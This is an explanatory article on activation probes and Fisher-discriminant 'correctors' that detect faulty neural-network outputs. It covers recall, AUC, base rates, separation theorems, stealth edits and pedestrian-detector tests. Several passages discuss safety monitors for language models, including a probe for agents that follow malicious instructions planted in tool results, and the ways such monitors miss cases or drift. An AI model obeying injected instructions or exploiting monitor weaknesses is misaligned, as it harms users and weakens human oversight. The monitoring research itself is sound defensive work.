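# Classifiers on a model's internal activations for detecting and filtering faulty outputs

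## Activations, classifiers and the ways to act on a detected fault

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a neural network computes while producing an output to estimate whether that output is faulty. Depending on the application, a fault might be a wrong label on a photograph, an invented fact, help with a cyberattack or a lie. The probe doesn't change the network. It only scores each output, and whoever runs the system decides what to do with those that score high.

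Much of the interest in probes comes from their low cost. Checking every request to a language model with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A probe costs less because it reuses activations that the first model has already computed.

### From an input to a point in space

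A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, which for a photograph are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Each unit in the layer multiplies these numbers by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer converts its input into the network's output. The image classifier ResNet-50 starts from 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, and its last block of layers produces 2,048 activations at each of 49 positions in the image.

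Language models apply the same principle to text. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), convert each token into a list of numbers and update that list layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to the list instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes it as the standard place to attach a probe. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and its residual stream has 3,584 activations per token.

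Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, one for the position across and one for the position up. Similarly, 3,584 numbers mark a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where distances, averages and flat boundaries have the same formulas as on paper. If the points of faulty outputs lie in one region and those of normal outputs in another, a boundary between the regions can be used to detect faults.

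A network computes its activations from its input, so they contain no information that the input lacks. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses a picture of a lion to explain why they are still useful. The image file printed as raw computer code holds at least as much information as the picture, but a person can recognise the lion quickly only from the picture. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states formally, for monitors of language models, that an unrestricted decision rule with access to the model's full input would do at least as well as any rule that uses the activations. Real classifiers have limited data and computing power, so it helps that the network has already done most of the processing.

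### Training a linear probe

The developer of a probe runs the network on a collection of inputs, stores the activations at one layer and labels each case as faulty or normal. A language model yields one list of activations per token, so the developer also has to choose a position, such as the last token of the prompt, or average over all of them. A fitting procedure then finds a weight for each activation and an offset *b*. For a new case with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the linear probe computes the score

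*w*·*x* + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

and flags the case if the score exceeds a threshold. The points that score exactly at the threshold form a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface of the same kind in more.

One common fitting procedure, logistic regression, converts each score into a probability and adjusts the weights in small steps until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. An older method needs a single step. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced it to tell species of iris apart by the length and width of their petals and sepals, in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936). Fisher asked which weighted sum of the four measurements gives the largest difference between the species' means relative to the standard deviation within a species, as Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on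 Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, recounts. The answer, now known as the Fisher discriminant, is

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ_faulty − μ_normal),

where the two μ are the groups' mean activations and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies within a group and how far pairs of them vary together.

An invented network with two activations and eight labelled outputs is enough to show the calculation.

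| Output | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Score *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 8.5 | Flag at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | −4.5 | no |
| Normal | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | no |
| Normal | 2 | 0 | −6.5 | no |
| Normal | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | yes |
| Faulty | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| Faulty | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | yes |
| Faulty | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | no |
| Faulty | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | yes |

The normal outputs have the mean (2, 1) and the faulty ones (3, 2), so both activations are on average 1 higher in faulty outputs. Within each group, *x*₁ has a variance of 2, *x*₂ has a variance of 0.5, and the two do not vary together. Fisher's formula therefore divides each difference by that activation's variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 2, or 1 and 4 after doubling both. The second activation gets more weight because the same difference is easier to detect when the spread is smaller. Fisher's ratio is 1.58 with these weights and would be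 1.26 with equal ones. The offset of −8.5 puts zero halfway between the average scores of the two groups.

Alain and Bengio named such classifiers "probes" when they attached them to the layers of image networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the general method to a series of studies, the earliest from 2015, that mostly looked for grammar and meaning in language networks. The aim at the time was measurement, and Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. On ResNet-50, the error of probes trained to name the object in a photograph fell steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Nothing in the training of ResNet-50 directly rewards this gradual improvement in the middle layers. Earlier work had not explained why linear readouts succeed.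 *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls their success surprising and proposes an explanation based on the architecture of the networks.

Probes do not always work better on deeper layers. Kramár and colleagues take activations from the middle of Gemini. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used probes to predict when language models fall for misleading cues in physics problems, and the best layer of a Llama model was layer 0, the list of numbers for each token before any processing. A probe there can pick up little beyond the choice of words.

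### Measuring a probe

Recall is the share of faulty outputs that the probe flags, which in the table is three out of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of normal outputs that it flags, here one out of four. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 removes the false positive, but the probe then misses a second fault and recall drops to 50%.

A third measure, AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty output scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half:

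AUC = P(*S*_faulty > *S*_normal) + ½ P(*S*_faulty = *S*_normal).

The four faulty and four normal outputs in the table form 16 pairs. The faulty output scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe would give 1.

Researchers like AUC because it lets them compare probes without choosing a threshold. An operator has to choose one, and a high AUC can then be misleading. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) mentions a safety classifier with 9 billion weights that has an AUC of 0.94 but a recall of only 30% at a false positive rate of 1%. Gao found a more extreme case with a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's results. The probe reached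 an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the result is weak evidence about this probe, but it shows how far AUC and recall can diverge.

Demanding high recall raises the false positive rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) examined probes for mistakes in the commands that language models send to software tools. At 90% recall, the false positive rate in the later layers averaged about 34% for models with 70 billion weights and between 50% and 60% for models with around 8 billion.

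### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1% are faulty, and its probe has a recall of 70% at a false positive rate of 10%. The probe catches 7,000 of the 10,000 faulty outputs and misses 3,000. It also flags 99,000 of the 990,000 normal outputs, so fewer than 7% of the 106,000 flagged outputs are faulty.

Better recall would hardly help, because even a probe that caught all 10,000 faults at the same false positive rate would be wrong in more than nine out of ten flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% while keeping recall at 70% would leave 9,900 false alarms, and about 41% of the flags would be correct. Developers therefore focus on the recall they can get at a very low false positive rate.

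The share of flags that are wrong is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov et al., 2018) cites reports that 98% of the matches from the London Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system were wrong, as were 91% of those in South Wales. It also cites statisticians' objection that these figures probably rest on a misunderstanding and that nobody can verify them from the published data. Whatever the true figures, a system that scans large crowds for a few wanted people can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong in most of its matches.

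False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks the same task repeatedly. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% false positive rate, ten independent checks will raise at least one false alarm on 40% of harmless tasks.

### Four uses of a flag

The simplest response is to withhold the output. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimal rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of *c*, a system that chooses between two classes should abstain whenever the probability of either class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system answers only when one class is more than 80% likely.

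When a language model writes its answer token by token, withholding that answer also depends on timing. Khatri's *Undercurrent*, a software library for running probes on live models, offers two modes. In one, generation waits for the probe, which can stop the answer before the next token or shortly after it, depending on the software that serves the model. In the other, the probe runs in the background without delaying the answer, but it can only record what happened. An operator who chooses the waiting mode must also decide whether to stop an answer or let it through when the probe fails or takes too long.

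A system can pass flagged outputs to a stronger check, either a person or a larger model. False alarms then do less harm, because the system checks a normal output again instead of refusing it. Engineers call a chain of such checks a cascade. In the example above, the stronger check would handle 106,000 outputs instead of a million, but it would never receive the 3,000 faults that the probe missed.

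A more ambitious use of a classifier is to replace or repair the faulty output. Gorban and colleagues propose a "corrector", which combines a classifier for likely errors with a new decision rule for the cases it flags. A language model's output can also be repaired by steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. Repair is harder when there are more possible answers. If the only options are yes and no, knowing that one is wrong identifies the right one, but a flag on one label out of a thousand, or on a sentence about someone's date of birth, still leaves many possible corrections.

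Finally, developers can collect the flagged faults and retrain the model on them. Gorban and colleagues object that retraining takes considerable resources and can introduce new mistakes or damage the system's existing skills. It can also make the probe unreliable, because the probe's weights were fitted to the old model's activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed across 16 updates of public language models. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons. With the same increase, a service with 990,000 normal outputs would go from about 10,000 false alarms to about 150,000. Setting the threshold again on stored harmless prompts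 brought the rate back to its target without new labels.

### What the method takes for granted

Every probe depends on reliable labels for faults, because wrong labels distort both the probe and the test of it. Labelling is easy when the question is whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, and harder when a request for computer code might serve either an attacker or a defender. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label such requests, and still suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors they measured.

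Faulty and normal outputs must also be separable in activation space. In the table they are not, because the faulty point (3, 1) lies inside the diamond formed by the four normal points, and no straight line can separate all the faults from the normal outputs. More examples would not change this. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same observation about classifiers in general: where the groups truly overlap, extra data of the same kind cannot separate them. The developer has to find other activations, use a more flexible probe, or accept the errors.

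Mathematical guarantees also usually assume that future outputs, both faulty and normal, will resemble those in the training data. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it requires that the examples used to build the corrector and the cases it is later applied to come independently from the same source. Even then, Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent normal cases to be 95% confident that a threshold's false positive rate is no higher than 5%. In practice the source often changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one collection of prompts did not work well on another, where the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that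 sounded harmful.

Repair also requires a way to produce a better output once a fault is detected. Good detection does not provide this. Gao cites earlier work in which a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 could make an agent less successful when its warnings triggered interventions. The base-rate example suggests one way this can happen. A repair rule that acts on every flag can fix at most 7,000 outputs but also changes 99,000 that were fine. If it spoils more than about 7% of those, the system produces more faulty outputs than it would without the probe.

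## Why a plane can separate one error from many correct cases in high dimensions

In the example with two activations, the faulty output at (3, 1) lay among the normal ones, and no straight line could separate it from them. With a hundred activations, other points very rarely surround one in this way, as long as the data are spread out enough. Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin, mathematicians at the University of Leicester, and their colleagues used this fact to build a method for correcting AI systems.

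### The corrector and its requirements

*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) describes a corrector, an external device that can read a system's inputs, activations and outputs. It combines a classifier for likely errors, which works the same way for any system, with a replacement rule that depends on the task. The correction is reversible because the original system stays intact inside the combined one. The paper leaves open whether people, other AI systems or feedback from the outside world label the errors.

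Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin (2018), in *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, require a corrector to be simple, leave the system's existing skills intact, learn without iteration, and allow new fixes that do not undo old ones. One corrector handles a single error or a group of similar ones, so a system with many errors needs a chain of them, each added to the system as corrected so far. When the chain grows long, they propose training the original system to reproduce the corrected system's outputs. This training is iterative, so it is slower than the individual fixes.

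In a chain, a later corrector can override an earlier one if the later classifier also flags the case the earlier one fixed. Each error must therefore be separable from the errors already fixed as well as from the correct cases.

### From one error to a plane

Suppose the developer has a large collection of correct cases and one error. The construction in the 2018 paper by Gorban and colleagues first centres the data by subtracting the collection's average from every point, which moves the average to the origin. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The developer drops the directions with very little variance, because a classifier that relies on them reacts strongly to small fluctuations. The last preparatory step, whitening, divides each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation, so that the data vary equally in every direction.

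After these steps Fisher's formula, *w* = Σ⁻¹(μ_faulty − μ_normal), becomes very simple. The covariance matrix Σ no longer has any effect, the mean of the normal group is zero, and the mean of the faulty group is the single error *x*. The weights are therefore the coordinates of *x* itself. A new case *z* gets the score

(*x*, *z*) = *x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*z*ₙ,

and the classifier flags it if the score is at least α(*x*, *x*), where α is a threshold between 0 and 1 and (*x*, *x*) is the squared length of *x*. The boundary is a plane at right angles to the line from the origin to the error. With α = 0.8, it crosses that line four fifths of the way out.

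Other methods can also find a separating plane, but they take more computation than the Fisher discriminant. The time to train a support vector machine, a standard iterative method, grows somewhere between the square and the cube of the number of cases. The Fisher discriminant takes time proportional to the number of cases, plus the time to invert one matrix.

### The volume calculation

The plane wrongly flags a correct case *y* if (*x*, *y*) ≥ α(*x*, *x*). Dividing by α and completing the square turns this condition into

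|*x* − *y*/(2α)| ≤ |*y*|/(2α).

The error *x* then lies in a ball with centre *y*/(2α) and diameter |*y*|/α. Every correct case has such an "excluded ball", which touches the origin and extends in the direction of that case. The plane separates the error from all the correct cases exactly when the error lies outside every excluded ball.

Suppose that all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions. No excluded ball then has a radius above 1/(2α). Volume grows with the *n*th power of the radius, so each excluded ball has at most (1/(2α))ⁿ of the volume of the unit ball. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere in the unit ball and there are *M* correct cases, adding up their excluded balls gives

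P(the plane fails) ≤ *M*(1/(2α))ⁿ.

For any α above one half, the right-hand side falls exponentially as the dimension grows. With α = 0.8, each excluded ball has at most 0.625ⁿ of the volume, which gives the following bounds for a million correct cases.

| Dimensions | Largest share of volume per correct case | Bound on failure for 1,000,000 correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | none (the formula gives 9,095) |
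| 20 | 0.008% | none (the formula gives 83) |
| 30 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 75% |
| 40 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.7% |
| 50 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.006% |
| 100 | 3.9 × 10⁻²¹ | about 4 in 10¹⁵ |

For a million cases in 10 dimensions, the formula's upper bound on the probability of failure is above 1, so it is uninformative. For the same number of cases in 100 dimensions, failure is practically impossible.

*The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) describes two features of high-dimensional space that help explain this result. First, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has less than 0.003% of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Second, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In *n* dimensions, the coordinate of a random point along any fixed direction is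 typically about 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions. A correct case would need a coordinate of about 0.8 in the direction of the error to cross the plane. In 10 dimensions the typical coordinate is 0.3, and with a million cases some will reach 0.8.

A chain of correctors needs a stronger result, that each point can be separated from all the others by its own plane. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points, so this takes more dimensions. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved that this holds with a probability above 99% for 2.7 million points drawn uniformly from the unit ball in 100 dimensions. They also considered a classifier that flags a case only if it lies beyond two perpendicular planes. The second plane can exclude the few correct cases that the first still flags. For one error among 2.74 million points, with the first plane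 at a distance of 0.71 from the origin, the bound on the probability of failure is about 10⁻⁹ with one plane and below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ with two.

### What the theorems assume

Real activations do not fill a ball evenly, and the 2018 theorem of Gorban and colleagues does not require them to. The correct cases can be any finite set of points in the ball, however they arose and however they depend on each other. Only the error has to come from a distribution whose density is nowhere more than *C*/*r*ⁿ times that of a uniform distribution over the ball, where *C* is a constant and *r* lies between 1/(2α) and 1. The bound on the probability of failure becomes *MC*(1/(2*r*α))ⁿ.

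Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, calculated how many correct cases a plane can separate from one error when α = 0.8, *r* = 0.75 and *C* = 1. In 100 dimensions, the plane separates the error from up to 828,180 correct cases with 99% probability, even if the error's distribution is in places 3.1 trillion times denser than a uniform one. With the same parameters in 50 dimensions, the guarantee covers only 91 correct cases.

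A factor of 3.1 trillion is a tight limit in 100 dimensions. If the errors were spread evenly over a ball of radius 0.6, their density would be about 10²² times that of an even spread over the unit ball. The theorem would then give no useful bound at α = 0.8, because *r* would have to be 0.6 and the smallest value allowed is 0.625. Errors that all lie on a line or a curved surface, a common pattern in real data, violate the condition completely.

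Another theorem covers distributions that Gorban and colleagues call "smeared absolutely continuous", which means that any region with exponentially small volume also has exponentially small probability. If points are drawn independently from such a distribution, then with high probability a plane can separate every point from the others, even when the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. This plane need not be the Fisher plane, so the developer may have to search for it iteratively.

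The Fisher plane does work for log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. Examples are the normal distribution and the uniform distribution over any convex body. For log-concave data in general, the guaranteed number of points grows exponentially with √*n* instead of *n*, so quadrupling the number of dimensions only doubles the exponent. Grechuk and colleagues show that this rate is close to the best possible for the class as a whole. For the normal distribution, the number again grows exponentially with *n*.

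Live data rarely arrive independently from one fixed distribution, a point Gorban and colleagues credit to Geoffrey Hinton. The 2018 theorem allows freedom in choosing the correct cases. Gorban and colleagues also offer a model in which the points may start anywhere, even in tight clusters, and each then moves by a random amount. Exponentially many such points are still separable, but the plane for each must use that point's original position as its origin. Data with pronounced clusters need a separate corrector for each cluster.

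### Effective dimension

The theorems depend heavily on the number of dimensions, which can be much smaller than the number of activations. Points on a straight line, for example, are one-dimensional even if each has a thousand coordinates. Gorban and colleagues therefore measure dimension by separability. They calculate how often the Fisher plane fails for random pairs of points in a real dataset, then look for the dimension in which it would fail equally often for evenly spread points.

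Albergante, Bac and Zinovyev (2019), in *Estimating the effective dimension of large biological datasets using Fisher separability analysis*, turned this into an algorithm. It centres and whitens the data, scales every point to length 1, computes the score of every pair, and finds the average share *p* of scores above α. For points spread evenly over the surface of an *n*-dimensional ball,

*p* ≈ (1 − α²)^((*n*−1)/2) / (α√(2π*n*)),

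and solving this equation for *n* gives the effective dimension. Small clusters lower the result because they create more inseparable pairs. Some are too small and fuzzy for standard clustering algorithms to find.

Gorban and colleagues tried the measure on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The neural network FaceNet turned each photograph into 128 numbers. After they dropped the directions with less than a tenth of the largest variance, 57 dimensions remained. They built a plane for each photograph and counted the planes that failed to isolate their photograph.

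| α | Photographs not separable from all others | Photographs not separable from those of other people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4,058 (30.7%) | 55 (0.42%) |
| 0.9 | 751 (5.7%) | 13 (0.10%) |
| 0.95 | 123 (0.9%) | 6 (0.05%) |
| 0.99 | 10 (0.08%) | 5 (0.04%) |

If the photographs were spread evenly through a ball in 57 dimensions, the bound at α = 0.8 would put the chance of failure for any one of them at about 3 in 100 million. The plane failed for nearly a third of them. The collection's effective dimension, measured by separability with all points scaled to length 1, was about 16 at α = 0.8 and 14 at α = 0.9. Counting only pairs of different people raised these to 27 and 19. In 16 dimensions, the volume formula gives no useful bound for 13,000 cases, but most photographs were still separable, so the method can work even without that guarantee.

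The few failures at α = 0.99 also helped identify labelling mistakes in the collection, where two pairs of identical photographs had different names.

### A detector for a single prompt

In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested detectors in language models, which have many more activations. They inserted the detectors into Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. Each detector was meant to recognise one prompt that the model had answered wrongly and change only the answer to that prompt. The prompts came from two collections of factual questions and statements. The researchers counted an answer as wrong whenever it differed from the collection's, even if it was true.

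The method adds a small block of computation to the model, usually about halfway through. The block takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, subtracts the average over ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, and scales the result to length 1. It then measures how similar the result is to the stored activations of the faulty prompt. If the similarity is below a threshold, the block outputs zero and the model runs as before. Otherwise, the block adds a stored vector that leads the model to the corrected answer. Each correction has its own weights, so a developer can delete one without changing the others.

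The detector needs no iterative training, but the vector that produces the new answer does. Sutton and colleagues find this vector by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train neural networks. Their method therefore meets the third requirement for a corrector in detecting errors but not in repairing them.

They first tested 1,000 corrections from each collection, one at a time, by changing weights in an existing block. In the middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt from the same collection set off a detector. With the added block, they installed 1,000 or 4,000 corrections at once, and false activations remained extremely rare except in the early layers of Mamba, where many detectors responded to prompts meant for others. They installed only corrections for which gradient descent had already found a working vector, so the results for the added block measure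 the detectors' selectivity but not the success rate of repairs.

The paper also gives a bound on false activations. If *n* is the intrinsic dimension of the activations, again defined by how often random pairs are inseparable, a random prompt sets off a given detector with a probability of at most

2^(−(1+*n*)/2).

An intrinsic dimension of 19 would limit false activations to about 1 in 1,000, and a dimension of 39 would limit them to about 1 in a million. In the three models, the intrinsic dimension was typically far below the number of activations. It was highest around the middle of each model, where the corrections also worked best.

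### Catching the next error

Each of these detectors is built to respond to a single prompt. A developer who fixes one error usually also wants to catch similar ones, and Gorban and colleagues define the generalisation ability of a corrector's classifier as its ability to recognise unseen errors. Under its own assumptions, the volume calculation shows that a plane lacks this ability.

The bound on the chance of a false alarm applies to any second point in the ball, whether that point is a correct case or another error. Suppose errors are spread evenly through the unit ball in 100 dimensions, and a developer builds a plane from one of them with α = 0.8. The chance that this plane flags the next error is at most 0.625¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10²¹. The plane rarely flags correct cases because it flags almost nothing except the error it was built from.

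Building a classifier from more examples of a class may not help it much in catching new members. Let *p* be the probability that a Fisher classifier built from one random member of the class catches another. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning* that a Fisher classifier built from *k* examples, with the same threshold, catches the next member with a probability between *p*ᵏ and 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 10%, five examples give a probability between 0.001% and 41%. If the class is widely scattered, *p* is tiny, and so is the upper limit.

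High dimension is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning, according to the same paper. In its example, the points of each class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the classifier is a plane halfway between the two centres. If the centres are 0.5 apart, the plane classifies about 99% of points correctly in 100 dimensions and about 80% in 10. If they are 0.1 apart, it classifies only about 69% correctly in 100 dimensions. More dimensions make the classes easier to separate only if the classes already differ.

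The Leicester group had begun to address generalisation two years earlier in *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2021). They distinguish memorising a given set of examples from learning a class, where the classifier must also catch new members drawn from the same distribution. They assume that the members of such a class lie in a ball of radius *v* without crowding into a tiny part of it. In high dimensions, the differences between the examples and the centre of the ball are then nearly perpendicular to each other, so they largely cancel out in the average. The average of *k* examples typically lies about *v*/√*k* from the true centre. If the centre is far enough from the origin relative to this gap, the probability of catching a new member approaches 1 exponentially fast as the dimension grows.

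The theorems also differ in which cases must be scattered. In the 2018 theorem, the errors must be scattered and the correct cases can lie anywhere, while in the 2021 theorem the correct cases must be scattered and the errors may sit close together in one part of the space.

How many further errors the plane catches depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the correct cases evenly fill the unit ball in 100 dimensions, and the errors fill a ball of radius 0.3 whose centre is 0.7 from the origin. The developer sees one error and places a plane perpendicular to the line from the origin to that error, 0.5 from the origin. This plane will almost always catch more than 99.9% of further errors and flag fewer than 3 in 10 million correct cases. If the errors were instead spread evenly over the whole unit ball, the same plane would catch fewer than 3 in 10 million of them.

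Success therefore depends on whether errors of the same kind have similar activations. Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that a class without a compact representation may require exponentially many examples. A later theorem in *Towards a mathematical understanding of learning from few examples* (Sutton, Gorban and Tyukin, 2022) replaces the ball with more general conditions. Learning from a few examples is likely to succeed if the new class is well separated from the old ones, the points of each class are close together, and the points of the new class lie in many different directions from their centre. The theorem gives upper and lower limits on the probability of success, but a developer with only a few examples cannot estimate them accurately.

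The face photographs offer some evidence that a plane can generalise. Of the 4,058 photographs that were not separable from all others at α = 0.8, 4,003 were inseparable only from photographs of the same person. The plane for one picture of a politician might also catch another picture of that politician but no pictures of anyone else. Gorban and colleagues take the ratio of 4,003 to the remaining 55 as a sign of strong generalisation. It is weak evidence for correctors, because FaceNet is explicitly trained to place pictures of the same person close together, while an ordinary classifier is not trained to group its mistakes. The ratio also does not measure what share of a person's other photographs each plane catches.

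Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, objects that the separation theorems describe points within one dataset and do not apply directly to two distinct classes. Zhang instead assumes that the classes have different means and that each class's variance, summed over all dimensions, stays below a fixed limit as dimensions are added. The spread of a class along a typical direction then shrinks towards zero, but the distance between two fixed means along a random direction shrinks at the same rate. The result therefore requires an extra condition on the direction of projection.

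Testing whether a real system's errors lie close enough together requires experiments on errors that were not used to build the corrector, such as the experiments with a pedestrian detector and a pottery classifier. Tyukin and colleagues later derived guarantees for such data from the observed distribution of scores, and these guarantees do not require high dimension.

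## Correctors tested on a pedestrian detector and a pottery classifier

One of the Leicester group's first tests used a network that detects pedestrians in street scenes. Such a network can miss a person or raise a false alarm by reporting one who isn't there. In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) dealt only with false alarms. These are simple to correct, because the system only has to delete the flagged detection. But the corrector cannot find people the network missed, and when it wrongly flags a real pedestrian, the system deletes a correct detection.

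### Single false alarms

The network was VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers of weights. The researchers trained it on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 pictures without any, until it classified all of them correctly. To search a video, they moved windows of several sizes across each frame, scaled the contents of each window to 128 × 128 pixels and passed them through the network. When the network detected the same pedestrian in overlapping windows, they kept only one detection. They compared the detections with the known positions of pedestrians to identify the false alarms. For each detection, they also stored 4,096 activations from one of the last layers.

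They first built a separate plane for each of 25 randomly chosen false alarms. The simplest version skipped whitening and placed each plane exactly at its false alarm. Each plane removed its false alarm, but also removed an average of 2.1% of the 114,000 training pedestrians, or about 2,400. The activations varied much more in some directions than in others, so the assumption that they evenly filled a ball was badly wrong.

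The Fisher discriminant, which takes these differences into account, removed all 25 false alarms without losing any pedestrians. The researchers could not apply it to all 4,096 activations because many directions had almost no variance, which made the covariance matrix nearly impossible to invert. Two standard tests gave 13 and 45 as the number of principal components to keep. The researchers tried 50 and 2,000, and both worked. The pedestrians in this test came from the network's training set, which it classified perfectly, so they may have been easier to separate than new ones.

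They then tested whether one plane could remove 25 false alarms together. With 50 components, the Fisher plane could not do this without also removing correct detections of pedestrians, but with more than 87 it consistently could.

### Three videos

The harder test used videos that the network had not been trained on. The group filmed one in the streets of Nottingham with an action camera and took the other two from the public INRIA and ETH collections. In the Nottingham video, the network made 2,896 correct detections and raised 189 false alarms.

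On this video, a Fisher plane built from one false alarm removed no real pedestrians. As the researchers built it from more false alarms, it removed more and more real pedestrians. A support vector machine trained for comparison removed 13 false alarms without losing any correct detections. Its performance also declined much more slowly than the Fisher plane's as the number of false alarms grew.

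| Video | Frames | Correct detections | False alarms | False alarms removed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham | 435 | 2,896 | 189 | 13 | 0 |
| INRIA | 288 | 490 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| ETH | 1,208 | 4,288 | 9 | 9 | 118 |

The table shows the results of the support vector machine. On the INRIA video, it removed 31 false alarms and one real pedestrian. On the ETH video, where more than 99.7% of the detections were already correct, it removed 9 false alarms and 118 real pedestrians, or about 13 pedestrians for each false alarm. This made the system worse on that video by any measure that counts a missed pedestrian as at least as bad as a false alarm.

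Gorban and colleagues trained a new filter for each video, using false alarms from that same video. The filter for the INRIA video removed all 31 false alarms, so a plane could separate them from nearly all the correct detections, but we can't infer from this that the filter would recognise a false alarm in another street.

There is some evidence that the Fisher plane generalises, because it removed considerably more false alarms from the Nottingham video than the researchers had used to build it. They therefore recommend it for small numbers of errors, and the support vector machine for larger numbers. However, consecutive frames of a video show nearly the same scene. If the network mistakes a signpost for a person in one frame, it may well do so in the next, and removing both errors is only weak evidence that the plane works on false alarms in general.

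### Why one plane struggles with many errors

The position of the plane explains why performance declined as the number of errors grew. Suppose *k* errors all lie at distance 1 from the origin, in directions perpendicular to each other. Their average is then 1/√*k* from the origin, or 0.2 for 25 errors. A plane that passes through all the errors, at right angles to the line from the origin to their average, is equally close to the origin.

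If the correct cases evenly fill a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, the share that lies beyond a plane at distance *d* from the centre is at most

½(1 − *d*²)^(*n*/2).

In 100 dimensions, this gives at most 3 in 10 million for a plane through four perpendicular errors and at most 6.5% for a plane through 25. Adding dimensions compensates for the shorter distance, which fits the finding that 25 false alarms required more than 87 components.

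It helps even more if the errors are similar. If every pair of the 25 errors is 60 degrees apart instead of 90, the plane lies 0.72 from the origin, and the bound in 100 dimensions falls to about 6 in 10¹⁷. One plane can therefore separate many errors of the same kind from correct cases, but errors of unrelated kinds move the plane closer to the centre, where the correct cases are.

One remedy is to sort the errors into groups and give each group its own plane. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, using a network that classifies photographs of hands signing the ten digits of American Sign Language. The network misclassified 1,760 of 10,000 test images. It made 410 errors on the digit four and 10 on zero, whose hand shape is unlike the others.

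The researchers used 1,408 of these errors to build correctors and kept 352 for testing. They reduced the activations to 174 principal components, whitened them and divided the errors into clusters with *k*-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. They built a Fisher plane for each cluster, and the combined system treated an answer as an error if any plane flagged it.

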